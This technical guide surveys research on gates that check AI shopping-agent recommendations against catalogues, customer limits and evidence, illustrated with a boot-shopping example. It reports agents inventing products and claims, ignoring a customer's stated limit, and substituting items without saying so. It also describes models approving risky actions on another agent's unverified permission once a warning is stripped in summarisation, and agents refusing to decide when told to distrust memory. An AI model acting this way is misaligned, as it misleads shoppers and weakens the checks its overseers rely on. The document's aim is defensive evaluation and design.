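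Where the check runs also matters. The smallest model requested only a few shares at a time. With a looser threshold, a check on just the data it received caught 18% of corrupted replies, while the same check on everything the tool had produced caught all of them.

A program that only compares each score with its previous value needs no trusted copy, but it missed the corruption completely when the data was wrong from the start. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the research, reports that asking the agent to check its own work also fails, because the self-check reads the same corrupted data. The paper also describes a check against what the model had learned in training. This check flagged the corruption in at least 99% of replies from one leading model, but the recommendations were no more suitable than before, so passing a warning back to the agent is not enough.

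In the outdoor shop, the gate should fetch pair A's price directly from the stock system rather than through the agent's search tool. If the search tool returns £11 instead of £110, a gate that reuses the tool's result will pass the wrong price.

### Unsafe and unsuitable items

An accurate listing can still be for something the shop shouldn't recommend, such as a recalled product or a game unsuitable for a child. Hui, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe and Human-Aligned Game Conversational Recommendation via Multi-Agent Decomposition*, describe a system from the games company Roblox that checks both the user's request and the recommendations for harmful content. The second check is needed because an innocent request can lead to a harmful game. The system blocked 97.9% of harmful requests in tests, but this figure doesn't measure how well it detects harmful games.

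Two models rank games using five factors, including popularity, the user's tastes and suitability for the user's age. If these factors are combined into one score, a game that is unsuitable for a child's age could still rank highly because it is very popular and closely matches the child's tastes. A gate should therefore treat an age limit as a pass-or-fail rule.

Recalls need a similar rule. Safety regulators and makers publish lists of recalled products, and a program can compare each item's maker and model number with them. Matching by product name alone would block every version of a product when only one was recalled. Some recalls cover only certain batches, and a shop's listing rarely shows the batch. If a recall covers boots of pair A's model made in March, the record doesn't show whether the pair in the warehouse is affected. The gate should then return "uncertain", and someone has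 to look at the label on the box.

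## Checking that an item fits the request, and choosing who judges

A real boot with an accurate listing can still be wrong for the shopper. Pair D costs £135, and the shopper asked for boots under £120. Checking the price is arithmetic, but other parts of the check are closer to opinion, and a gate should handle them differently.

### Hard limits and judged fit

A hard limit is a condition that an item either meets or doesn't, such as a budget, a size or a delivery date, so a program can test it. Judged fit covers needs that can't be checked against any single field in the item's record, such as "good for beginners", so a model or a person has to assess it.

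In *PCN-Rec* (2026), a model proposes a list of items and states which conditions each one meets. A program must verify the list before it goes out, because a model can write a plausible justification for a list that breaks the rules. In MACS, the single-merchant shopping system, Huang and colleagues turn each limit into a database filter, so "under $1,000, no HP" returns only non-HP laptops priced at $1,000 or less. Some entries in their catalogue had "New" or "Recertified" in the brand field, which would let an HP laptop through, so a second filter looks for the excluded brand in the product title.

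Filters can also reject good items. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, a comparison with an empty field never counts as true. A filter for boots of 1.3 kg or less therefore drops every boot with no recorded weight. The gate should mark those boots "unsupported" instead of treating them as too heavy.

Some judged needs can be turned into conditions that are easier to test. Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had experts do this for a set of difficult shopping requests in *ShoppingComp*. The experts turned "a rice cooker suitable for a family of three to four" into a capacity of about 3 litres. For walking boots, "good for beginners" might mean light, supportive at the ankle and comfortable from the first day. A program could then check the weight, and a model could look for ankle support and comfort in the description and reviews.

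But the family never asked for 3 litres. A 2.8-litre cooker would fail a strict comparison but might suit them perfectly. A condition the system inferred should count as evidence about fit, but it shouldn't be enough by itself to reject an item.

### Limits that change during a conversation

The gate has to test each item against the limits that apply when the reply is sent, and it can't rely on the agent to keep track of them. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models follow even a single instruction less well as a conversation gets longer. The decline is much steeper when users add several instructions one after another, as shoppers usually do.

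*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 490 simulated conversations in which the user's requirements changed, grew or conflicted. The models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of them. They tracked multiple conditions well but were weaker at detecting when a later request no longer made sense given what came before. Some failures may come from flaws in the test, since reviewers found problems in 13 of the 100 scenarios they examined. The paper's marking method would also suit a confirmation gate. A model picks out the relevant statements in the final answer, and fixed code decides whether they meet the requirements.

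A gate can read the limits from a stored list that the system updates after every message. Each entry should give the limit's value, the item it applies to, and whether it is a requirement or a preference. If the shopper adds "my son needs a pair too, nothing over £60", that limit applies only to the son's boots, but a gate that stored one budget per conversation would apply it to every pair and reject pair A.

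Huang and colleagues compared MACS, which uses such a list, with GPT and Gemini models that had the catalogue but only a prompt to keep them within the limits. When a shopper lifted an earlier ban on a brand, MACS responded correctly every time, GPT 20% of the time and Gemini never. Failing to lift a ban is a false rejection, because it hides products that the shopper has just agreed to consider. When limits accumulated over several messages, MACS succeeded 100% of the time, GPT 60% and Gemini 40%. The test had only ten scripted scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little.

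The list can be wrong too, because a model usually fills it in. If the shopper's "about £120" becomes a maximum of £120, the gate will reject a £122 boot that the shopper might have accepted. The agent can mention the limits it is using so that the shopper can correct any mistakes.

Limits can also conflict. If the shopper asks for full leather, then under 800 grams, then under £120, the shop may have no boot that meets all three. A gate that tests each boot separately will reject every one, and only a check across the whole set of results will show that the conditions conflict.

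### Near misses and welcome suggestions

Whether an item counts as relevant depends partly on the definition the judge receives. *PRECISE* (2026) includes the prompt for a model that judges search results at Amazon. Under that prompt, an item is relevant if it meets some of the customer's criteria, but not if it merely goes with the product, such as a case for a phone.

Those rules make sense for a page of search results, but a gate that copied them would pass some items it should reject and reject some it should pass. It would pass pair D because a walking boot partly matches the request. It would also reject a £6 waterproofing spray that the agent suggests for pair A, although the shopper might be glad of it.

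The gate can avoid this by judging each item in the role the draft gives it. A boot offered as an answer to the request has to meet every requirement. If the agent presents a £122 boot as "£2 over your budget, but lighter", the gate should check that both statements are true and that the difference is small enough to be worth mentioning. The spray is an accessory, so it doesn't need to be a boot, but the gate should check that it works on pair A's material.

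Some limits should not be relaxed in this way. When a search finds fewer than three products, MACS drops the least important optional specifications and shows the shopper which ones it dropped. It never relaxes a price ceiling or a brand ban. The fixed ceiling protects shoppers who can't spend more, but it also hides the £122 boot from those who would have paid the extra £2. A system should never relax an allergy or safety requirement, however good the alternative is.

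### How often relevance judges agree with people

Tou and colleagues built a product verifier from Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google Search. It decides whether a recommended product meets each requirement in the request. It agreed with people on 81% of individual criteria and on 84% of overall verdicts for a question.

The overall figure is higher because a product fails if it misses any requirement. If the verifier correctly fails pair D on price but wrongly accepts it as waterproof, its overall verdict on D is still right.

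A good product is rejected if the verifier wrongly fails it on even one requirement. The same problem arises when a gate checks many claims about one item. When most candidates are unsuitable, a verifier's overall agreement with people can hide these false rejections. In one ShoppingComp task, only 3 of 34 gaming mice met every requirement, so a verifier that rejected all 34 would have agreed with people on 91% of them. A shop should therefore measure agreement separately for suitable and unsuitable items.

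Tou and colleagues also tried three models as judges. All three ranked the shopping agents in the same order, though their scores varied. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but a gate acts on individual verdicts, so disagreements between judges can matter even when they don't change the ranking.

People disagree about relevance too, so agreement with them is a limited measure of a judge's accuracy. In *OptAgent* (2025), two annotators rated 287 pairs of searches and products on a three-point scale and gave the same rating only 64.1% of the time. In *KuaiSearch* (2026), three annotators agreed on 93% of labels. These annotators had worked on shopping search, trained with written guidelines and had to justify every label. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a shop should define "fits" in writing before it measures any judge.

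Researchers often report kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026), kappa between a model and human experts was 0.81 on whether a home product belonged to the right category. In *NormasTCU* (2026), on searches of Brazilian legal texts, kappa between models and people was only 0.32 to 0.53. It was 0.55 to 0.73 among people and 0.63 to 0.91 among models, so agreement between two models was weak evidence that a person would agree with them.

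### A verifier trained to weigh conflicting evidence

The most detailed recent test of relevance judging is in *Learning to Adjudicate* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba. It describes CADRE, a system that gives each search-product pair one of seven labels. Two of the labels, strong match and substitute, count as relevant. The other five are kinds of mismatch, such as the wrong brand, the wrong model, or an accessory instead of the main product.

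1. Three copies of the same model examine the pair separately. One compares 14 attributes and marks each as matching, conflicting or unspecified. Another applies the platform's written relevance rules. The third looks at what earlier customers searched for and clicked on.
2. A fourth copy, the verifier, reads the three reports and chooses a label. It can overrule all three.
3. If the three disagreed, the verifier asks each of them one question about the disputed evidence. They revise their reports without seeing one another's, and the verifier decides again.

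Only the verifier receives special training, on pairs that people have labelled. Shu and colleagues tested the system on 18,710 pairs, about half of them irrelevant, and reported its precision and recall for irrelevant products. The last column uses these figures to estimate the share of relevant products wrongly rejected, assuming exactly equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant products.

| Judge | Correct label | Irrelevant products caught | Relevant products rejected |
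|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no special training | 64.3% | 72.0% | about 18% |
| One model, trained | 79.6% | 89.9% | about 14% |
| Three reports, untrained verifier | 63.7% | 89.7% | about 31% |
| Three reports, trained verifier | 83.1% | 88.2% | about 9% |
| The same, with questions (CADRE) | 83.3% | 88.4% | about 9% |
| Small model trained with CADRE's help | 78.1% | 84.7% | about 15% |

All the judges except the small model had the attribute criteria, written rules and customer history. The trained verifier caught slightly fewer irrelevant products than the trained single model, but it rejected about a third fewer relevant ones. The untrained verifier was the strictest judge, so adding models without training them could have made a gate much worse for sellers and shoppers. The round of questions raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

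CADRE is too slow and expensive for live search, so Alibaba uses it to help train a much smaller model. In a seven-day test on 10% of users, the smaller model raised the share of strongly relevant results, weighted by search traffic, by 0.3 percentage points over the existing system. Clicks per view rose by 0.76%. Because the smaller model was trained on 1.64 million labelled pairs, this comparison doesn't isolate CADRE's contribution.

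### Asking the agent to check itself

The simplest way to add a judge is to ask the model that wrote the draft whether the draft is right. *MADRec* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares this with using a separate checker. In its recommender, a language model writes a factual claim about each item and quotes the passage it relies on. A small model, the evidence consistency validator, then estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. Weakly supported claims lower the item's ranking.

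The small model was trained on about 12,300 claims labelled by GPT-4o. For the test, two people labelled 500 new claims from each of three catalogues. The small model and the model that wrote the claims judged the same claims.

| Catalogue | Unsupported claims caught: separate checker | Unsupported claims caught: self-check | Supported claims rejected: separate checker | Supported claims rejected: self-check |
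|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 20 of 400 | 24 of 400 |
| Books | 90 of 120 | 81 of 120 | 23 of 380 | 26 of 380 |
| Beauty products | 68 of 90 | 61 of 90 | 20 of 410 | 23 of 410 |

The separate checker had lower rates of both kinds of error in all three catalogues. Across all catalogues combined, it caught 76% of unsupported claims, compared with 68% for the self-check, and wrongly rejected 5.3% of supported claims, compared with 6.1%.

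This is good evidence for a small checker trained on the shop's own kind of claims, but weaker evidence that using a separate checker helps in itself, because the language model had no such training. A different untrained model might have done no better than the self-check. Both methods missed about a quarter or more of the unsupported claims.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether later stages would correct a mistake introduced on purpose. They removed the right item from one stage's top ten and let the rest of the system continue. In MADRec, one agent studies the user's history, another studies item descriptions, and each responds to the other. The item was still missing at the end in 1.8% of cases with MADRec, compared with 11.5% when a single agent reviewed its own work with the same number of model calls. A second agent was not enough by itself, since the figure was 11.2% with two agents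 when feedback ran in only one direction.

Shu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.6% when their three examiners could read one another's reports during revision, perhaps because they settled on a shared answer too early. The two results are hard to reconcile fully because the systems and tasks differ. For a gate, it is safer to give the checker the claim, the record and the shopper's limits, but not the agent's argument for its choice.

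A checker also needs its own evidence. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo had GPT-5 mini rank ten products by how likely a customer was to buy each one next. In one version, a second call criticised the ranking, using only the information the first call had seen, and a third call revised it. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.720 without the extra calls and 0.692 with them. The criticism led the model to abandon some good answers. In a gate, the same mistake would mean rejecting items that fit the request.

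### How errors add up

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's formula, which gave a four-boot reply a 19% chance of containing a bad item, also gives the chance that a system with several components produces at least one invalid output:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is component i's chance of an uncorrected error, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the components. Suppose the outdoor shop's system has five components (search, drafting, claim extraction, matching and judging fit), each with a 2% chance of an uncorrected error. The chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one error is 9.6%.

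The formula assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one component makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The true figure would be 2% if the five errors always occurred together and 10% if no two ever did. So as long as each 2% is right, the formula can overstate the risk considerably but understate it only slightly.

The greater danger is that a test can underestimate how many errors the checker misses. Suppose 10% of the agent's claims are false and the checker misses 20% of the false claims in a test made of planted errors. That suggests 2% of claims would be false and unnoticed. But if the checker is a similar model with the same blind spots, it might miss 60% of the agent's real mistakes. Then 6% of claims would be false and unnoticed, and the chance of at least one such error among five claims would be 27%.

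Components also change one another's errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) passed answers along chains of up to three models, each of which could see and rewrite the earlier versions. In the longest chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first and last models, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models evidently removed some invented claims and damaged some correct ones. Multiplying the error rates of each model measured alone would not predict either change.

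### Several models voting

Shared blind spots also weaken a vote. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad items and their misses are independent, 1% of bad items get past both. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each checker's miss rate. With a correlation of 0.56, that share would be about 6%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong on the same case 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

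Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judgments from five smaller open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, had an error correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4.

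The errors of leading models and small ones overlapped much less, with a correlation of 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones gave a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A shop that wants variety should check that the extra judges are accurate enough.

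*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer to a gate's task because it resembles comparing a claim with a catalogue record. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

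Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. These sets were designed to include many sentences that people also disagree about, so accuracy would probably be higher on plain product facts. Still, a gate shouldn't treat a unanimous vote as proof.

Changing the judge's supplier or model type may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in Hossain and colleagues' later test, leading models from different companies overlapped about as much as those from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, faster models built for making decisions also made errors that overlapped with those of ordinary language models. A program that compares £135 with £120 isn't trained on the same text as the agent, so it is unlikely to make the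 same errors.

The voting rule also affects false rejections. If three independent checkers each wrongly reject 5% of good items, a gate that stops an item after any objection will reject 14% of them, while one that requires two objections will reject 0.7%. The difference is smaller when the checkers make the same mistakes, so a shop has to measure it on labelled examples.

### What each choice costs

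Rules take the least computation of any check because they need no model call, and most of their delay comes from fetching the data. In MACS, a read took 446 milliseconds from the database and 36 from a cached copy. A small trained checker like MADRec's can run on the shop's own computers, but someone has to label examples and retrain it when the products or the agent's writing change.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo measured the costs and delays of using larger models. Their task was ranking products, not checking claims, but it gives a sense of the relative costs. The table covers 400 typical customers and another 400 with unusually varied purchases, but its costs and delays are for the typical group only.

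| Method | Model calls | Cost per 1,000 requests | Delay | Quality: typical customers | Quality: varied purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | $2.17 | 15 seconds | 0.720 | 0.632 |
| Ranking, criticism, revision | 3 | $8.31 | 55 seconds | 0.692 | 0.625 |
| Two models debating | 4 | $9.33 | 63 seconds | 0.721 | 0.635 |
| A plan, three rankings, a final decision | 5 | $11.21 | 38 seconds | 0.716 | 0.647 |

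The three rankings run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. The extra calls made almost no difference for typical customers and gave a small improvement for those with varied purchases. MADRec, which combines two agents, a judge and the small checker, made five model calls per user, took 36 seconds and cost half a US cent. *HIERA* (2026), which uses several Claude models to assess relevance, also takes about 36 seconds and lists the delay as a limitation.

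At these prices, delay is usually a bigger obstacle than money. A half-minute wait would be acceptable for Flipkart's Review Agent, but not for every reply in a live chat. The outdoor shop could run its rules on every boot and send only claims such as "good for beginners" to one separate model, which would judge all four boots at once. It could then send only doubtful cases to a second model, much as CADRE adds further questions only when its examiners disagree. But cases where the first model is confidently wrong would never reach the second, so to find them the shop would also have to send a random sample of confident verdicts to a person.

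## What to do with an item that fails the check

Two of the four pairs of boots in the draft reply to the shopper have failed the check. Pair C has no catalogue entry. Pair D costs £135, above the £120 limit, and its record doesn't mention waterproofing. The gate now has to turn the draft into a reply that can be sent.

### Matching the response to the fault

| What the gate found | Usual response |
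|---|---|
| The item isn't in the catalogue | Remove it |
| The item breaks a stated limit | Remove it, or offer it openly as a near miss |
| Too few good items remain | Look for a real replacement |
| The record contradicts a claim | Correct the claim from the record |
| The record doesn't settle a claim | State the uncertainty |
| The faults affect several sentences | Send the draft back to the agent with reasons |
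| Only the user has the missing information | Ask the user |

The agent can remove C because the shopper has never heard of it and loses nothing without it. If the shopper had asked for C by name, ignoring it wouldn't help, so the agent should say that the shop doesn't sell it.

Correction works well for prices and sizes, since a program can copy the right value from the record. But a correction can change whether the item meets the user's limits. If the draft had priced D at £115, the gate could correct that to £135, which would put D over budget. The gate therefore has to check the item against the limits again after it corrects a claim.

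A statement of uncertainty should name the missing fact. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a parent asks whether a digital piano will connect to an old speaker with a 6.35 mm cable. The agent answers that it should, because most digital pianos support external speakers. "Should" makes the answer sound careful, but the agent hasn't looked at the piano's ports. It should have checked them, asked about the speaker if necessary, and admitted any remaining doubt. Similarly, an agent should tell a shopper "the listing doesn't mention waterproofing" rather than "D may be waterproof", which still encourages them to buy D.

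For D, though, admitting the doubt isn't enough. The shopper asked for waterproof boots, and D is too expensive anyway, so the gate should remove it. Two other sentences in the draft then need attention: "All four can arrive by Friday" is wrong, and "I like the look of D best" refers to a boot that is no longer there. If the records and delivery lookups support the remaining claims, the final reply could be:

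> Pair A is waterproof and costs £110, £10 under your budget. Pair B is also waterproof and within budget, and it's lighter. Both can arrive by Friday.

The draft didn't mention that B was waterproof. The shopper needs to know this, but it is a new claim, so the gate has to check it before the reply goes out.

If the shopper had asked about D by name, the agent would have to discuss it:

> Pair D costs £135, which is £15 over your budget, and its listing doesn't mention whether it's waterproof. Pairs A and B meet both of your conditions. Would you like to compare those two?

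### Replacing an item with a similar one

Sometimes removal leaves too little to offer. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4Rail*, faced this with an agent that recommends meals for train passengers in China. Their catalogue has over 200 dishes for each of 33 cities. When three models recommended dishes without seeing the catalogue, fewer than 60% of the dishes were in it. LLM4Rail handles the others in five steps:

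1. A model drafts a list of dishes from the conversation and the passenger's age, gender and home city.
2. A program matches each dish to the nearest catalogue entry, by spelling or by meaning.
3. The model compares each match with the original dish and discards irrelevant matches.
4. For each dish left without a match, the model fills in the attributes that the catalogue uses, such as cuisine, spiciness and suitability for children.
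5. A program finds the real dish with the most similar attributes and adds it to the list.

Unlike BIGRec, LLM4Rail can reject a poor match (step three), but step five then always supplies a replacement, however weak the resemblance. In the paper's example, the catalogue has no "Angus Beef Burger", so the passenger gets a "Spicy Chicken Burger". That may be fine for someone who wants any burger, but it's a bad choice for a child who dislikes spicy food.

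Li and colleagues tested the method with a simulated passenger. With the Qwen3 model, recall (how often the list included a dish the passenger wanted) improved by 6.0% for one recommendation, 8.7% for five and 0.4% for ten. The comparison system did no matching, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting names and how much from replacing dishes.

For pair C, the gate should search for waterproof walking boots under £120 that can arrive by Friday, then run the full check on whatever it finds. It should use the shopper's requirements rather than look for boots similar to C, because C doesn't exist and its attributes are guesses.

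### Substitutions the user didn't ask for

Replacing C does no harm if the shopper never knew about it. But if the shopper asked for a particular boot and the agent offers another without saying so, the shopper may buy the wrong one. LLM4Rail's ticket search handles this better. When it finds no train from Chongqing Station to Chengdu Station, it looks for trains between other stations in the same cities, then shows the passenger three to choose from.

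Agents can't be relied on to ask the user first. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Some details were in the user's history, and the agent could get others only by asking. In 13 tasks, the user's preferred option was unavailable, and the agent was supposed to tell the user and then follow their wishes about alternatives, or stop. Across all the tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked for only 44% of the details it could not have known. It scored 91.6% for carrying out the required actions but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks.

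When Ning and colleagues added a separate stage for questions, the agents asked more and completed more tasks correctly, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary. A gate can be more selective by comparing the item in the draft with the one the user named, and requiring an explanation or a question only when they differ.

### Sending the draft back with reasons

When several sentences need changes, the agent can usually rewrite them better than a program can, but the gate has to send it the reasons each item failed. For the boots, the gate could send back: "C has no catalogue entry. D costs £135, which is over the £120 limit, and its record has no information on waterproofing. Keep A and B."

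LLM4Rail provides some evidence that telling the agent why something failed helps. When a ticket search fails, the agent gets a short report with the cause and a hint, such as a list of stations reachable from the departure station. Adding these reports to an ordinary agent raised its accuracy on ticket questions from 42.7% to 45.6% with GPT-4o and from 52.0% to 54.7% with DeepSeek-V3.1. With Qwen3, accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

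*Collab-REC* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated feedback to recommend cities for a trip. Three agents each propose ten cities. One focuses on the traveller's preferences, another on the cities' popularity, and the third on sustainability. A moderator, an ordinary program, looks up every city in a knowledge base of 200 European cities. It then combines the proposals into a joint list of ten and sends each agent comments and a list of rejected cities. In the next round, an agent may change at most three cities on the joint list.

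The moderator scores a city each time an agent proposes it, and adds up the scores over the rounds:

score = (s + r − h) / position

Here s is the share of the agent's assigned conditions that its cities meet, r measures how stable its list is between rounds, and h is the share of its ten cities that are invalid. A city is invalid if it's outside the knowledge base or already rejected, so an agent loses points each time it proposes a rejected city again. The penalty applies to the agent's whole list, so one invalid city also lowers the scores of the nine valid ones, much as if the gate lowered pair A's score because pair C was in the same draft.

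Removing the penalty hardly changed the results. The agents had the list of cities in their prompts, and only about 0.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's first proposals were invalid, so the penalty rarely applied.

The rounds of feedback had a larger effect. On 900 synthetic travel requests, Banerjee and colleagues measured the average share of the traveller's conditions that the recommended cities met. With Gemini, a single agent scored 0.520 and three agents scored 0.616 after one round. Further rounds raised the score to 0.648 when the moderator stopped early, after 3.7 rounds on average. When the system always ran ten rounds, it scored 0.617, almost the same as after one round.

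One possible reason is that the rejected list only grows. In this version, the moderator permanently bans a city from the joint list if even one agent leaves it out of its next proposal, so good cities can be lost. The score fell less, from 0.636 to 0.621, in a milder version that requires two agents to leave the city out.

None of these scores beat the 0.676 scored by recommending the most popular cities to everyone, whatever they asked for. Collab-REC recommended a much wider range of cities, which was one of its aims, but its scores are weak evidence that feedback makes recommendations fit better than a simple rule would.

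The prompt also requires agents to return exactly ten cities and to choose the closest available one if none fits perfectly. It gives Porto as a replacement for Lisbon, which isn't in the catalogue. An agent following these instructions can't report that only six cities fit, and a traveller who wanted Lisbon may never learn why it's missing.

### When to stop repairing

A gate that sends every failed draft back for a rewrite could keep the shopper waiting indefinitely. Four rounds of Collab-REC took about a minute with Gemini. Repeated rewriting can also make a draft worse by introducing errors into sentences that were correct.

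Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for this. Let b be the probability that the current draft is sound, α the chance that a repair fixes a faulty draft, and β the chance that it spoils a sound one. The expected gain from one more repair is:

(1 − b)α − bβ

Repair raises the chance that a draft is sound only if that chance, b, starts below α / (α + β), where α is the share of faulty drafts that repair fixes and β is the share of sound drafts it spoils. If α is 60% and β is 10%, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. Repair then raises the chance by 25 percentage points when b is 50% and lowers it by 6.5 points when b is 95%.

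A rejected draft can still be more likely sound than faulty. If 99% of an agent's drafts are sound, and the gate stops 90% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones, then about 92% of the drafts it rejects are sound. Rewriting them would, on average, do more harm than good, so the gate should first repeat the doubtful check with a different method or better evidence.

Wu and colleagues tested their rule on mathematics problems and tool use, not catalogues. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics, it produced a correct final answer 60.6 percentage points more often than always making five repairs, and it made 0.72 repairs on average. They also warn that a checker's pass rate can rise while true quality falls. For example, the boot agent might change "waterproof" to "made for wet trails". A checker looking for the first claim could pass the second, even though the shopper would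 still expect the boots to keep water out.

Their rule decides only whether to attempt another repair. It would keep the current draft when repairs stop, but a gate can't send out a boot that doesn't exist. The outdoor shop could use this procedure:

1. A program corrects anything that the record settles, such as a price.
2. The agent gets one chance to rewrite the other failed parts, with reasons. The sentences that passed stay as they are, which keeps β low.
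3. The gate checks every changed sentence and runs the full check on any new item.
4. If an item fails again, a program removes it and any sentence that depends on it, and the rest goes out.
5. If no item is left, the agent explains which limit rules out the available boots and asks whether the shopper can change it.

One repair attempt is a reasonable default for a live chat. In Gupta's credit card test, one chance to fix errors barely lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate, so a second attempt may achieve little. A shop can measure α and β on a few hundred labelled drafts before and after repair, and allow another attempt if the formula supports it.

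The fifth step prevents an empty reply. "No results found" doesn't tell the shopper which limit to change, and may be wrong if the gate rejected good boots. "The only waterproof pairs that can arrive by Friday cost £125 or more" lets the shopper choose between waiting and spending more. If the shopper won't change either limit, the agent should accept that the shop has nothing suitable.

### Guards during a shopping conversation

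RealWorldShop tests how responses like these work over a whole conversation, using 3.28 million real products and about 1,200 shopping scenarios. One model simulates a customer who reveals their needs gradually, changes their mind and may leave. Another judges whether the conversation ended in a purchase decision the customer could act on.

Yang and colleagues' own agent keeps a record of the customer's requirements, chooses when to search or ask a question, and checks products against the requirements before it recommends them. If nothing meets every firm requirement, it searches again with adjusted conditions or tells the customer about the problem. Three guards then act on the result:

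- **FabricationGuard** compares claims about price, features, availability and compatibility with the latest product records. It removes unsupported claims or rewrites them as uncertain.
- **StateConsistencyGuard** blocks recommendations that rest on outdated limits or on products the customer has rejected.
- **ToolBudget** limits repeated searches. When the budget runs out, the agent has to answer from the evidence it has or admit that it isn't sure.

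One of the paper's examples shows why the second guard is useful. An agent recommends a ceiling light that needs an 85 mm hole. The customer replies that the hole is 75 mm and can't be recut. The agent says it understands, then recommends the same light because it's brighter. Blocking that reply would force the agent to look for a light that fits a 75 mm hole.

To measure what each part contributes, Yang and colleagues removed one at a time:

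| Version | Successful conversations | Customer left early |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Without the three guards | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Without product search and evidence | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Without control over when to ask or search | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Without the record of requirements | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| The trained model alone | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The test removed all three guards together, so the lower success and extra early exits can't be attributed to the loss of any one guard. The parts also seem to depend on one another, since the version that lacked only the guards did barely better than the trained model alone, which succeeded in 65% of conversations. The same guards might therefore help a different agent much less, or much more.

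The customers were also simulated, and real shoppers might be more annoyed by a reply full of uncertain statements, or more grateful for it. Without the guards, the accuracy of recommendations fell from 1.31 to 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the quality of the reasons given for them fell from 1.31 to 1.16. This suggests that the guards improved what the agent wrote about products more than its choice of products.

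### When the "unverified" label disappears

A rewritten claim can lose its warning later. Suppose the gate lets the agent mention pair D with a note that its waterproofing is unconfirmed. Another model summarizes the conversation when it ends and stores "Shopper considered pair D, waterproof, £135". When the shopper returns, D is no longer new, and the claim looks like one the gate has already approved.

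In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how much such a loss matters. The experiment used 40 risky actions that a system should approve only with verified permission, and 16 safe ones. A model read a note about each action and decided whether to approve it. In one version, the note attributed the claim of permission to another agent and marked it as unverified. In another, the note stated only that the action had permission.

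Removing the warning raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5 14B, and from 48% to almost 100% with GPT-4o mini. Some models ignored the warning, including Mistral 7B, which approved every risky action even when the warning was there.

Hu then passed the marked notes through a model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage. Nobody tried to deceive the system. Three models had approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact, but they approved 57% to 81% after the two rewrites. A better summariser kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but often moved it to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the permission. When the test was repeated with this summariser and two of the models, they still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions.

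The warning also led the three models to reject between 47% and 100% of the safe actions, whereas they rejected none after the rewrites. It made them more cautious about everything but no better at telling safe actions from risky ones. These were mostly small, older models deciding on permissions, so the percentages don't carry over to product claims. The problem may still be relevant, though, because a shop's agent also summarises and stores what it has learned.

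*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a similar loss in a system that passes messages between people through several agents. Details disappeared at each handover, and the final answers presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested a simple form of this, with labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. Models had to heavily compress both these notes and notes that put the same doubt in brackets. Across 60 claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%, respectively. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help.

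Even with fields, the doubt was often lost, although in many of those cases the claim was lost too. A shop can avoid this by having a program copy the status from one step to the next, so that no model can rewrite it. For D, the stored entry would contain the claim "waterproof", the agent's draft as its source, the status "unsupported" and the time of the check.

The agent also has to respond sensibly to that status. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two commercial memory products stored a passing remark about a colleague's promotion as plain fact. A later conversation, which the products never processed, showed that the colleague had lost the role, and the agent still granted 69% to 75% of that person's requests. In related tests, marking a stored fact as unverified helped some models and had no effect on others. Telling the agent to distrust its memory made it refuse to decide,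 even when the memory was right. When they could check a reliable directory, all three models tested decided correctly every time.

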